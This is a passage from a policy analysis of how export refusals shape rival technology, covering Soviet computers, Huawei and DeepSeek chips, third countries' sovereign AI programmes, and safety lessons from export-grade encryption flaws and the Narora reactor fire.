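Much of the top of the market returned to American suppliers. In Kuvelkar's 2019 list of India's fastest computers, the first three were Crays, one of them owned by the weather centre. C-DAC's best entry, PARAM Yuva II, came seventh, running on Intel processors at about a tenth of the leader's measured speed. C-DAC had continued to design the network that links a machine's processors, which is difficult and valuable work. PARAM gave India skills and a better bargaining position, but not an independent supply of chips.

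### Soviet computers and the choice to copy

The Soviet Union faced a stricter embargo for much longer. Most countries in its bloc had built experimental computers by the end of the 1950s, but none had a stable computer industry. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a common family of machines modelled on the System/360 from IBM, then the dominant American manufacturer. The shared design allowed the machines to run software written for IBM computers.

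Production began in 1972. By 1975, according to CIA sources, the bloc had made only 10 to 15 percent of the machines it had planned. It eventually built more than 15,000 and exported one model to India, Yugoslavia and China. The embargo helped to create a large industry, but it copied IBM's designs, and IBM had usually moved to newer ones by the time a copy was ready.

The copies also differed slightly from the originals. Soviet engineers spaced the pins on their chips 2.5 millimetres apart, while Western manufacturers used a tenth of an inch (2.54 millimetres), which made the Soviet chips very hard to sell in the West. When the bloc collapsed and customers could buy Western computers, most of the bloc's hardware industry disappeared.

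The Soviet case is a strong counterexample to the idea that refusal is enough to produce independent capability. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians, a huge military budget and decades to build a rival computer industry, but it still ended up copying IBM. Planning failures probably did as much harm as the embargo, so the case cannot show how well a better-run country would have done.

### China's supercomputers after 2015

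In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer then the fastest in the world. American officials believed China was using such machines for work on nuclear explosives. The following year another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, became the fastest, using processors designed in China.

TaihuLight is weaker evidence for the effect of refusal than it looks. An earlier Sunway supercomputer used Chinese processors in 2011, and a new processor usually takes several years to design. The refusal may have brought the programme more money but cannot have started it. Tianhe-2 is a better test. Its engineers kept the main Intel processors but replaced the Intel accelerators, which did much of the calculation, with a Chinese design. The upgrade nearly doubled the machine's measured speed.

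Both machines were still among the world's four fastest in November 2019, according to the ranking that Kuvelkar summarises. China had 227 of the 500 systems on the list, and 470 of the 500 used Intel processors. Even if the other 30 were all Chinese, 197 of China's systems used Intel processors. China had built substitutes for a few prestigious machines, but most of its supercomputers still used American processors.

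### Satellite navigation

Europe and China both built alternatives to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, although the United States had never cut off their ordinary users. The United States deliberately reduced the civilian signal's accuracy until May 2000, and it could deny the service in a crisis. The European Union's Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China completed BeiDou's worldwide coverage in 2020.

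Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou are probably the clearest case of a threat producing real independence. Both have their own satellites, ground stations and signals, and would keep working if GPS were shut off. Fear of a cut-off was only one motive, since Europe also wanted contracts for its space industry and China needed guidance for its weapons. Both could also afford to build their own systems even though GPS was already free to use.

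The United States and the European Union agreed in 2004 to make the civilian signals of GPS and Galileo work together. An ordinary phone now combines signals from several systems to find its position, so users hardly noticed the split. An independent system can therefore remain technically compatible with the one it was built to replace.

### Huawei's chips since 2022

China's AI chip programme also began before the October 2022 controls. Huawei released the first version of CANN, the software for programming its Ascend AI chips, in 2018, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The ZTE ban came the same year.

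The controls have since removed much of Huawei's competition in China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Domestic pressure on Chinese companies to use Chinese hardware has also contributed to that fall.

At first, Huawei's chips relied on foreign parts. The company had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC in Taiwan, according to an estimate in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025. Like C-DAC, Huawei had combined its own design and software with parts it could not get at home, although C-DAC bought its processors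 legally.

Epoch AI estimates the two companies' production as follows. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4,500,000 |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1,500,000 | 5,900,000 |
| Compute, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23,000,000 |
| Best chip's speed on 4-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 |

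Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 percent as much compute. The Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's two newest chips, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Buyers who want to run AI models rather than train them may care more about how fast a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chip may provide as much memory speed for the money as Nvidia's.

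Chip production depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Even 240,000 may be too high, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume.

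Huawei is trying to catch up. It plans to present a memory design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). It has also brought its next training chip forward by nine months, to early 2027, as the Russian publisher Открытые системы reports in *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The earlier launch will help less if Huawei lacks enough memory for the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

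### DeepSeek and the problem of useful speed

A chip also needs software, and customers willing to find its faults. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek and Huawei have made progress since then. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June 2026 to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights. Post-training is the later stage in which developers refine a model. The initial training is harder and takes far more computing. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chips worked well for running models but still had trouble with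 training them.

On September 30 DeepSeek released versions of several of its software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade in which Huawei provides hardware that DeepSeek cannot buy elsewhere and DeepSeek provides demanding work that shows Huawei what to fix. They consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028, whereas Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel tested the new chip, which gives their view some weight, but small tests cannot show how thousands of chips will behave during months of training.

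DeepSeek's next model, V5, may soon provide a better test. DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) traces the news to a Chinese financial newspaper that cited several industry sources. *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* (The Information) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive has told investors that training on Chinese chips is a major priority. If V5 succeeds, China will have a working alternative for training advanced models, though still a small one.

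### Why few countries could do the same

A defender of export controls can accept all of this and still think the controls work. China has a huge home market, a chip industry that was already large, and a government that has made self-sufficiency a priority. Malaysia, Brazil and Kenya lack this combination, and India has only part of it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind them. They conclude that most states could run models on their own equipment but could not train models at the leaders' pace.

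The defender can also argue that delay is valuable. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than Nvidia is making in 2026. A lag in chips does not translate directly into a lag in models, because good engineers can do more with less computing. But a government that wanted a few years to prepare defences against dangerous models would consider such a delay a substantial success.

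The third part of the reply is that C-DAC could build a supercomputer because other companies were selling fast, general-purpose processors for ordinary uses. Goswami classes the restrictions on supercomputers as a "fragile bloc", a term for controls imposed by countries that hold important parts of the supply chain but have too little support from other countries. Such controls work only if outsiders cannot replicate those parts.

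Outsiders will find it much harder to replicate an advanced AI chip. A country could try C-DAC's method of linking many weaker chips, as Huawei does in systems that join 384 Ascend chips, but Huawei designs those chips itself and has Chinese factories to make them. Using ordinary parts also limits performance. One version of the Ascend 950 appears to use a cheaper, more widely available type of memory, and it can move data to and from that memory only half as fast as the older 910C can.

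This reply is convincing for nearly every third country when it comes to building independent capability. But these countries might still switch to another supplier, and China may be able to supply them if its production grows.

### When refusal is likely to build a rival

In the cases with the strongest results, work had started before the refusal. Sunway had its processors, Huawei had its first AI chips, and Indian laboratories had started on parallel computing. The refusal then helped these programmes win money and attention. A country without such a programme first has to train engineers and find suppliers, and by the time it has a product, the country that refused the export may have changed its policy.

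The programme also needs customers who will accept a worse product for several years. The American controls have given Huawei many such customers, including DeepSeek, whose engineers are now helping to improve Huawei's software. C-DAC had a much smaller protected market and lost many of its best potential buyers when Cray returned. Soviet manufacturers kept their customers for decades without becoming competitive, so manufacturers with a protected market also need pressure to improve.

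A moderate limit on chips may do less to create rivals than a complete refusal. India's planned supercomputer would have used only a fifth of the country's cap under the AI Diffusion Rule. Indian companies within the cap would have had little reason to buy a slower Indian chip. The government might still have paid for one as insurance against a stricter rule, but a chip bought only as insurance will improve slowly.

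The riskiest policy for a supplier that wants to keep its lead may be to cut off a capable country until a rival is established there, then reopen sales. Some buyers will return, as India's forecasters did, but others will have adapted their software to the rival's hardware and will remember the interruption. China's largest developers are close to that point. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 in China, while DeepSeek was preparing to move its training to Huawei chips.

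### How far the technology diverges

Independent suppliers have diverged less from existing technology than one might expect. Soviet engineers copied IBM partly so that they could run its software. C-DAC supported standard programming languages so that scientists could move their programs to PARAM. GPS, Galileo and BeiDou work together in the same phone. In each case the newcomers wanted existing software, users or skills, and compatibility was the easiest way to get them.

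Huawei has the same incentive. It wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). In *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang (2026) reports in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that developers are turning to compatibility layers, software that lets programs written for one chip run on another. Chips differ most in their hardware and the software closest to it, where engineers have to write separate instructions for each make. Developers can move a trained model's weights from Ascend to Nvidia chips once they have suitable software for both.

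This weakens the claim that separate supply leads to separate technology, which is the third step of the complaint about common safety. DeepSeek and an American developer may use different chips and still build models that work in much the same way, with many of the same faults. They could also learn from each other's accidents, if they and their governments were willing to share what went wrong.

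## What third countries have done since 2025

Since January 2025, a few governments outside the bloc have taken steps towards buying chips elsewhere or designing their own, as they would if doubts about American supply were splitting AI development. More have bargained with Washington for better terms or tightened their own checks on chip shipments, and most of the national AI programmes launched outside the bloc run on American hardware.

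### India and Europe in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule caused more resentment than hardship. According to *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, India's cap was far above its demand at the time. The institution worried more that the national allowance might have run out for foreign companies' engineering centres in India, and that investors and engineers might have left for favoured countries.

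Indian purchases have since come closer to the cap than the institution expected. The government's main programme had about 38,000 AI chips by early 2026 and was seeking another 10,000 in October. If each were as fast as an H100, those 48,000 chips would have nearly filled the three-year allowance of 49,900. The chips vary in speed, and the rule didn't count small orders or purchases by validated companies, so India would probably have stayed under the cap. But the cap could have started to limit its purchases by 2027.

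The rule also put European Union members in different tiers. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, point out that a cloud company with Austrian customers might have built its data centre in Germany to avoid needing a permit. They expected the quotas to make little difference in the short run, but reported bad feeling in many European capitals. Two European commissioners publicly objected on the day Washington announced the rule.

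In August 2025, three months after Washington stopped enforcing the rule, the EU said in a joint trade statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. It made these offers in a negotiation that was mostly about tariffs, so they do not show what the EU would have agreed to for access to chips alone.

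### What the Gulf states offered

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has bargained harder than any other third country and has had more to offer. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) cites reports that the UAE has spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. The UAE also has a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company's allocation exceeded the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole middle-tier country. Both companies had to accept security and reporting requirements.

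G42's break with its Chinese suppliers was the Emirates' best-known concession, but the country also aligned its national security standards with American ones. Joshi concludes that this made it more dependent on Washington and less on Beijing. It still kept several important Chinese partnerships. It also gained some leverage by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies, which would lose money if Washington cut the country off.

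Saudi Arabia has followed a similar course. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and it too has accepted American rules on the technology.

### India's agreements

India has bargained with less money and made fewer visible concessions. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips, chip-design software and manufacturing equipment. Kotasthane (2026), in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, warns that membership does not guarantee India a set number of chips at a set price. Singapore's experience supports the warning, since it joined two months before India and the United States still put it on the licence list in November. Kotasthane also considers the frequent changes in American policy a strategic risk in themselves.

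India also made an agreement with the Emirates. In February 2026 an Emirati university, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to set up an eight-exaflop supercomputer in India, capable of eight billion billion operations per second. The Emirates will pay for it, and Indian law will govern the data. Joshi presents the deal as a model of "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts foreign suppliers but keeps control over how it uses the technology. The deal gives India another source of money, but American export rules will still apply to the chips because they are American.

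### Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbours

South-East Asian governments have mostly responded by policing the trade in AI chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The United States put both countries on its list more than a year later, which suggests that such measures were not enough to keep a country off it.

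The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, describes allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without chips. On November 13, three days before BIS issued its rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left and, if so, whether they had left lawfully.

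Malaysia's imports of computing equipment rose steeply after the United States restricted sales to China, and the Takshashila Institution cites reports that Chinese companies were the main customers of the country's data centres. The November rule threatens that business and gives American-owned centres an advantage over local ones. Okun and Viterale (2026) argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology systems, and that this is becoming harder.

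None of the South-East Asian governments openly defied the November rule. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting its industry. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country was prepared, adding, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment". Thai officials plan to look more closely at data centres.

Singapore's statement was more carefully worded. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two ministries said Singapore did not condone companies using their links with it to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. They promised to act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws, and said they were exploring with the Americans "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. The ministries offered cooperation without promising to enforce American law, much as the European neutrals did in the 1980s.

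By November 17, Singapore and the US had agreed to stay in contact about the investigations into Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by the next day they had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access. On December 1, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said it could shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). That praise is hard to reconcile with Singapore's place on the list, unless Helberg meant that the country was going to be removed from it.

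### India's chips and models

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, ten months before the Diffusion Rule. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, puts its budget at about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, with more than 40 percent going to compute. Private companies bid to install the chips, and the government subsidises start-ups and researchers who rent time on them. Users pay about 65 rupees (well under a dollar) an hour for a chip.

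In the first round of India's programme, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 chips, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. According to Joshi, all of the roughly 38,000 chips in the programme by early 2026 came from American companies. India's national computing service had not reduced the country's reliance on American chips.

The service has had trouble finding enough users. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Spread over the whole fleet, that comes to

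9,318,000 ÷ 38,000 ≈ 245 hours

All the chips running together could do that much work in about ten days. The figure may leave out the developers of large national models, who need far more time than a typical research project. But a senior official also said in October that there was not enough demand in India (Business Standard, *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government now plans to let the companies sell computing to customers anywhere in the world. It will buy five years of computing time in advance on the next 10,000 chips. The November rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies will apply to any sales abroad.

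The government has had more success with models. Sarvam AI, an Indian start-up, trained one with 105 billion weights on the mission's chips and released it in March 2026 for anyone to download. It concentrates on India's ten most widely spoken languages. Kotasthane calls it the first Indian model of this size that did not start from a foreign one. It is smaller than the best American and Chinese models, but it may be large enough for a rural clinic that wants to answer patients in Tamil or Marathi.

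India's plans for its own AI chip are much less advanced. After the Diffusion Rule, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of having one by 2029, and the Takshashila Institution suggests that this could have been a response to American controls. Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports that on November 6, 2026, he said officials were still finalising the roadmap. He also said India aimed to become the world's "application capital", which suggests that it expects to use other countries' chips.

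Nearly all of the 25 largest companies that design chips but do not make them have design centres in India. Eight plants for packaging and testing chips are under construction there, along with one commercial chip factory. But foreign companies own most of the designs, so Indian engineers' skills do not give India a supply of chips it controls.

### Brazil and Switzerland

Brazil's main programme, its national AI plan of July 2024, also came before the American rules. It proposed spending about 23 billion reais through 2028, including on a supercomputer intended to be among the five most powerful in the world. By early December, the US licence requirement for such a machine's chips had been in force for only 16 days, too short a time to tell whether Brazil would negotiate, tighten its customs checks or change its plans.

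Switzerland, which the Diffusion Rule left in the middle tier, has gone further in building its own model. Two Swiss universities led the development of Apertus, which they trained from scratch on a national supercomputer with Nvidia chips. The Canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one from the American company Meta, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The universities launched their joint AI initiative in December 2023, so the Diffusion Rule cannot have prompted it, though concern about depending on foreign companies may have.

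### What national programmes can achieve

Governments often call such programmes "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a country controls itself. The most detailed survey of them is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. By June 2026 it listed 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries.

The projects are far less independent than their name suggests. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these involve an American company. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The analysts conclude that a country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies mainly swaps one kind of dependence on American technology for another. This conclusion is a little too harsh, because a government's own chips would at least keep working after a cut-off.

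The cost of independence depends very much on what a country wants to do. Woodward and Rogoyski give these rough figures:

| Aim | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Adapt an open-weight model to a national language | Under $10 million per model |
| Test models and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Run models on domestic computers for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
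| Build a cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Carry out one training run for a leading model in 2027 | More than $1 billion |

A country that pays for a large cluster also needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity to run it, and researchers whom American companies want to hire. It would have to keep investing, because a leading model does not stay ahead for long. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian research institute oiip, concludes that states other than the United States and China can choose only between different forms of "managed dependency".

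Matching the performance of older models is becoming much cheaper. Better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026. A determined government can therefore build something like last year's model, which is good enough for many public services but may not be good enough to defend against an attacker using this year's.

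### Huawei chips and Chinese models

Few third countries have switched to Chinese chips. The CNAS index names four chip designers that recur in national projects, all of them American: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras. Huawei has had few chips to spare for foreign buyers.

American pressure has also made switching to Huawei chips riskier. In May 2025 BIS warned US and foreign companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips without its permission could bring criminal and administrative penalties, because it said Huawei had made them in breach of US rules. The following week a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Ascend hardware, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Malaysia may have had several reasons for the withdrawal, but its timing is unlikely to have encouraged other buyers.

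Kotasthane notes that India already keeps Huawei out of its mobile networks, and expects it to keep Huawei's Ascend chips out of its AI infrastructure too, because it does not want to rely on hardware from a geopolitical rival. India would still have this reason to avoid Chinese chips if American ones became harder to buy.

CNAS found almost no Chinese open-weight models in national AI projects before 2025, but by mid-2026 they appeared in the projects of six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kazakhstan built its national model with technical help from another Chinese developer, 01.AI. American models are still more common. Meta's Llama is a base model for 14 of the 25 projects that disclose one.

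Price and quality seem to explain much of this. Qwen is free to download and supports many languages. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of its regional model on Qwen in late 2025. It emphasised the model's performance in South-East Asian languages and its ability to run on an ordinary laptop, and did not present the choice as a way to escape American controls.

Some analysts make that argument. Kotasthane writes that India can use open Chinese models "without depending on either China's hardware stack or America's goodwill", and that it should oppose attempts to restrict them. Officials may privately agree but avoid saying so because they need American chips, so their public reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives. There is little sign so far, however, that export controls were the main motive.

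### How much of the building came from doubt

CNAS counted 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Together these are half of the 184 projects in the index, so governments launched as many in those twelve months as in the previous two and a half years. The United States enforced no national caps on chips in that period, so the caps themselves cannot have pushed governments to build. Uncertainty about what would replace the caps might have, along with better models, cheaper computing and the example of other countries.

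There is some direct evidence that uncertainty is influencing governments. CNAS reports that more of them are training models from scratch because they worry about being cut off, and that the number of such models has roughly doubled every year. CNAS (2026) had already argued in February that many countries were hedging against changes in American policy. But governments also say that they want local jobs, control over sensitive data and models that work in their languages, and they would want these under any export rule.

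Countries in the top tier have also been building, which makes the tiers look even less important. Japan, which was in the top tier, and the Emirates are the only two countries that stand out as investors, and together they account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending. South Korea, also in the top tier, supported a model with 519 billion weights that a group of its companies trained on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, partly to reduce reliance on foreign models. In France, the AI company Mistral borrowed $830 million, none of it from American banks, to build a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If being in the middle tier were the main reason to build, these top-tier countries should have been building less than the others. They may instead have been reacting to a wider doubt about the United States that being in the top tier did not remove.

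The second step in the common-safety argument, that doubt leads states to build or switch, therefore holds only weakly for third countries. Doubt has probably added money and political support to domestic data centres and models, but it has led few buyers away from American chips, and the governments with the most at stake have mainly tried to secure more of them. This could change. The CNAS figures end in June 2026, too early to include projects that governments began because of the Fable shutdown, and a country that wanted to replace Nvidia today would have to wait until another supplier had enough chips to sell.

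### Countries with less to offer

Few governments could copy the Emirates. It takes a great deal of money to offer investments that Washington will notice, and cheap energy and land for American data centres also help. India has a huge market and is useful to the United States as a counterweight to China. Singapore has capable investigators and hosts many American companies. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract foreign partners to a data-centre campus, but it has far less to bargain with than a Gulf state.

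Disclosed investment is just as uneven. Ten countries account for about 90 percent of it, and 40 percent of the countries in the index have only one project. Abu Dhabi's government has a $3.54 billion cloud service with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The University of Cape Town is using a grant of about $4.2 million to build a computing centre for African researchers, which it hopes will serve 300 users by the centre's third year.

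Poorer countries can tighten their customs checks, but that takes trained staff and brings them little unless the US government rewards it. They can also adapt an open-weight model, as Uganda has done with Qwen. Ugandan developers could download the weights without promising anything to the US or Chinese government. Access to future versions is less certain, because the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing them.

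## Whether separate development was less safe: encryption, reactors and aircraft

Few third countries have moved far from American AI, so there is little direct evidence of what happens to safety when one does. Encryption, nuclear reactors and airliners have been under export controls for much longer, and their histories can be used to test the last step in the common-safety complaint, that separate development is less safe.

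So that outsiders can check the comparison, a technology counts as less safe here if it causes more accidents for the same amount of use, if attackers can break into it more easily, or if its operators hear less from outsiders about its faults. The last of these is a risk rather than a harm, because a badly informed operator can avoid accidents for years by luck. Some countries would also have run their reactors or airlines badly even without export controls.

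### Encryption weakened for export

During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to break. *FREAK*, a guide from DigiCert, which issues security certificates for websites, explains that the rules limited exported web software to 512-bit keys for RSA, a common encryption method.

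American and foreign browsers had to reach the same websites, so the designers of the web's security standards included both strong and "export-grade" methods. The US government later relaxed the rules, and by 2000 browsers could use stronger encryption. But many servers kept accepting the weak methods so that old software would still work.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack on these leftovers, called FREAK. It works as follows:

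1. A browser asks a website's server for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
3. The server sends a 512-bit key, and a bug makes the browser accept it.
4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers spent only about $100 to break the weak key on the website of the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking agency. Servers usually kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could use one broken key against many visitors.

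Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to find out how many servers still accepted export-grade RSA:

| Servers offering secure web connections (HTTPS) | March 3, 2015 | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

Fifteen years after the rules changed, the weakness exposed people on both sides of the old control. A week after the announcement, the list of vulnerable sites still included those of the US Senate, India's Axis Bank, the Brazilian presidency, a large Chinese bank and an Iranian one. The affected browsers included Internet Explorer and Safari, which Americans also used.

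Logjam followed two months later. It was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open connection. It exploited a flaw in the security standard itself rather than the browser bugs behind FREAK. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, report that 8.4 percent of the 539,000 secure sites they found among the top million domains were vulnerable. More than nine-tenths of the vulnerable sites used one of two prime numbers. After a week of calculations on each number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

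Adrian (2016), one of the Logjam researchers, argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its rules before engineers wrote the standard. This is convincing, because the engineers had little other reason to include a deliberately weak option. The control therefore caused the weakness, though it also depended on buggy browsers and on server operators who left the old methods on for years. The scans counted servers open to attack and do not show how many people attackers harmed.

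However, the harm came from a weakened product inside a shared standard, not from separate development. If foreign countries had built entirely separate systems, the weak keys would have had less chance to spread back to American users. Compatibility made it easier for newcomers such as C-DAC and Galileo to fit in with existing technology, but it can also spread a fault.

### Indian reactors after 1974

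India's nuclear industry is a better test of separate development. Its first power reactors came from the United States and Canada. Canada formally ended nuclear cooperation in May 1976, two years after India's nuclear test, according to CCNR's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* recounts that the United States stopped nuclear exports to India a few years after the test and urged other suppliers to do the same. Indian engineers went on to build more reactors based on Canada's CANDU design.

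Specialists have found many faults in how India ran its reactors. *Safety First?* (Ramana and Kumar, 2010) describes repeated fires, oil leaks and spills of radioactive heavy water, often similar to earlier ones. In 1994 about 130 tonnes of concrete fell from the inside of a containment dome under construction at Kaiga. In 2003 six workers at a reprocessing plant received high doses of radiation after a valve failed in an area with no radiation monitors.

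India's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB), also lacked independence, because it reported to a commission whose chairman ran the department that owned the reactors. A. Gopalakrishnan, who led the board from 1993 to 1996, oversaw a secret report on 134 safety issues, according to Outlook India's *'Threat Of A Serious Nuclear Accident Is Real'*. The company that operated the reactors accused him of alarmism in Frontline's *An alarmist view on nuclear safety* (1999).

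The critics have strong evidence of bad practice, but no accident rate to compare with other countries'. The lack of a catastrophe does not show that the reactors were safe either, as Ramana and Kumar point out. Whether isolation was to blame depends partly on what the operators knew before their worst accident.

### The fire at Narora

Early on March 31, 1993, two turbine blades broke off at the Narora power station in northern India. The turbine shook so violently that pipes carrying hydrogen burst, and the gas caught fire. The flames spread to leaking oil and then to the cables that supplied the plant's electricity, including its backup power. About ten minutes after the blades failed, smoke forced the staff out of the control room.

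Operators had shut the reactor down within 39 seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. Some climbed the building with battery lamps and opened valves by hand to release boron, which stops the nuclear reaction from restarting. Others used diesel fire pumps to circulate cooling water. It took 17 hours to restore power, and the instruments in the emergency control room did not work. No radioactive material escaped, according to the event report published by the Laka Foundation. The report rates the accident at level 3 on an international scale that runs to 7.

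In 1989 the American company General Electric warned the turbine's Indian manufacturer about a design flaw that had cracked similar blades around the world. The manufacturer prepared new drawings and recommended a change, but the operator did nothing until months after the fire. Blades had already sheared off at an Indian reactor in 1983.

The cables had a similar history. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, American regulators required extensive changes to protect reactors from fire, and other countries followed. Narora started up in 1989 with four sets of backup cables in the same duct and no fire-resistant barrier between them, although a cable fire at another Indian reactor had disabled four pumps in 1985.

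Export controls probably did not cause the Narora fire, because the most important safety advice had reached India. Isolation may have made the industry more insular, but its managers ignored lessons from their own reactors as well as from foreign ones. Indian engineers also got something important right when a domestic review committee added the boron system to the design, as AERB's *PHWR Based Nuclear Power Projects* describes.

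### The contact that remained

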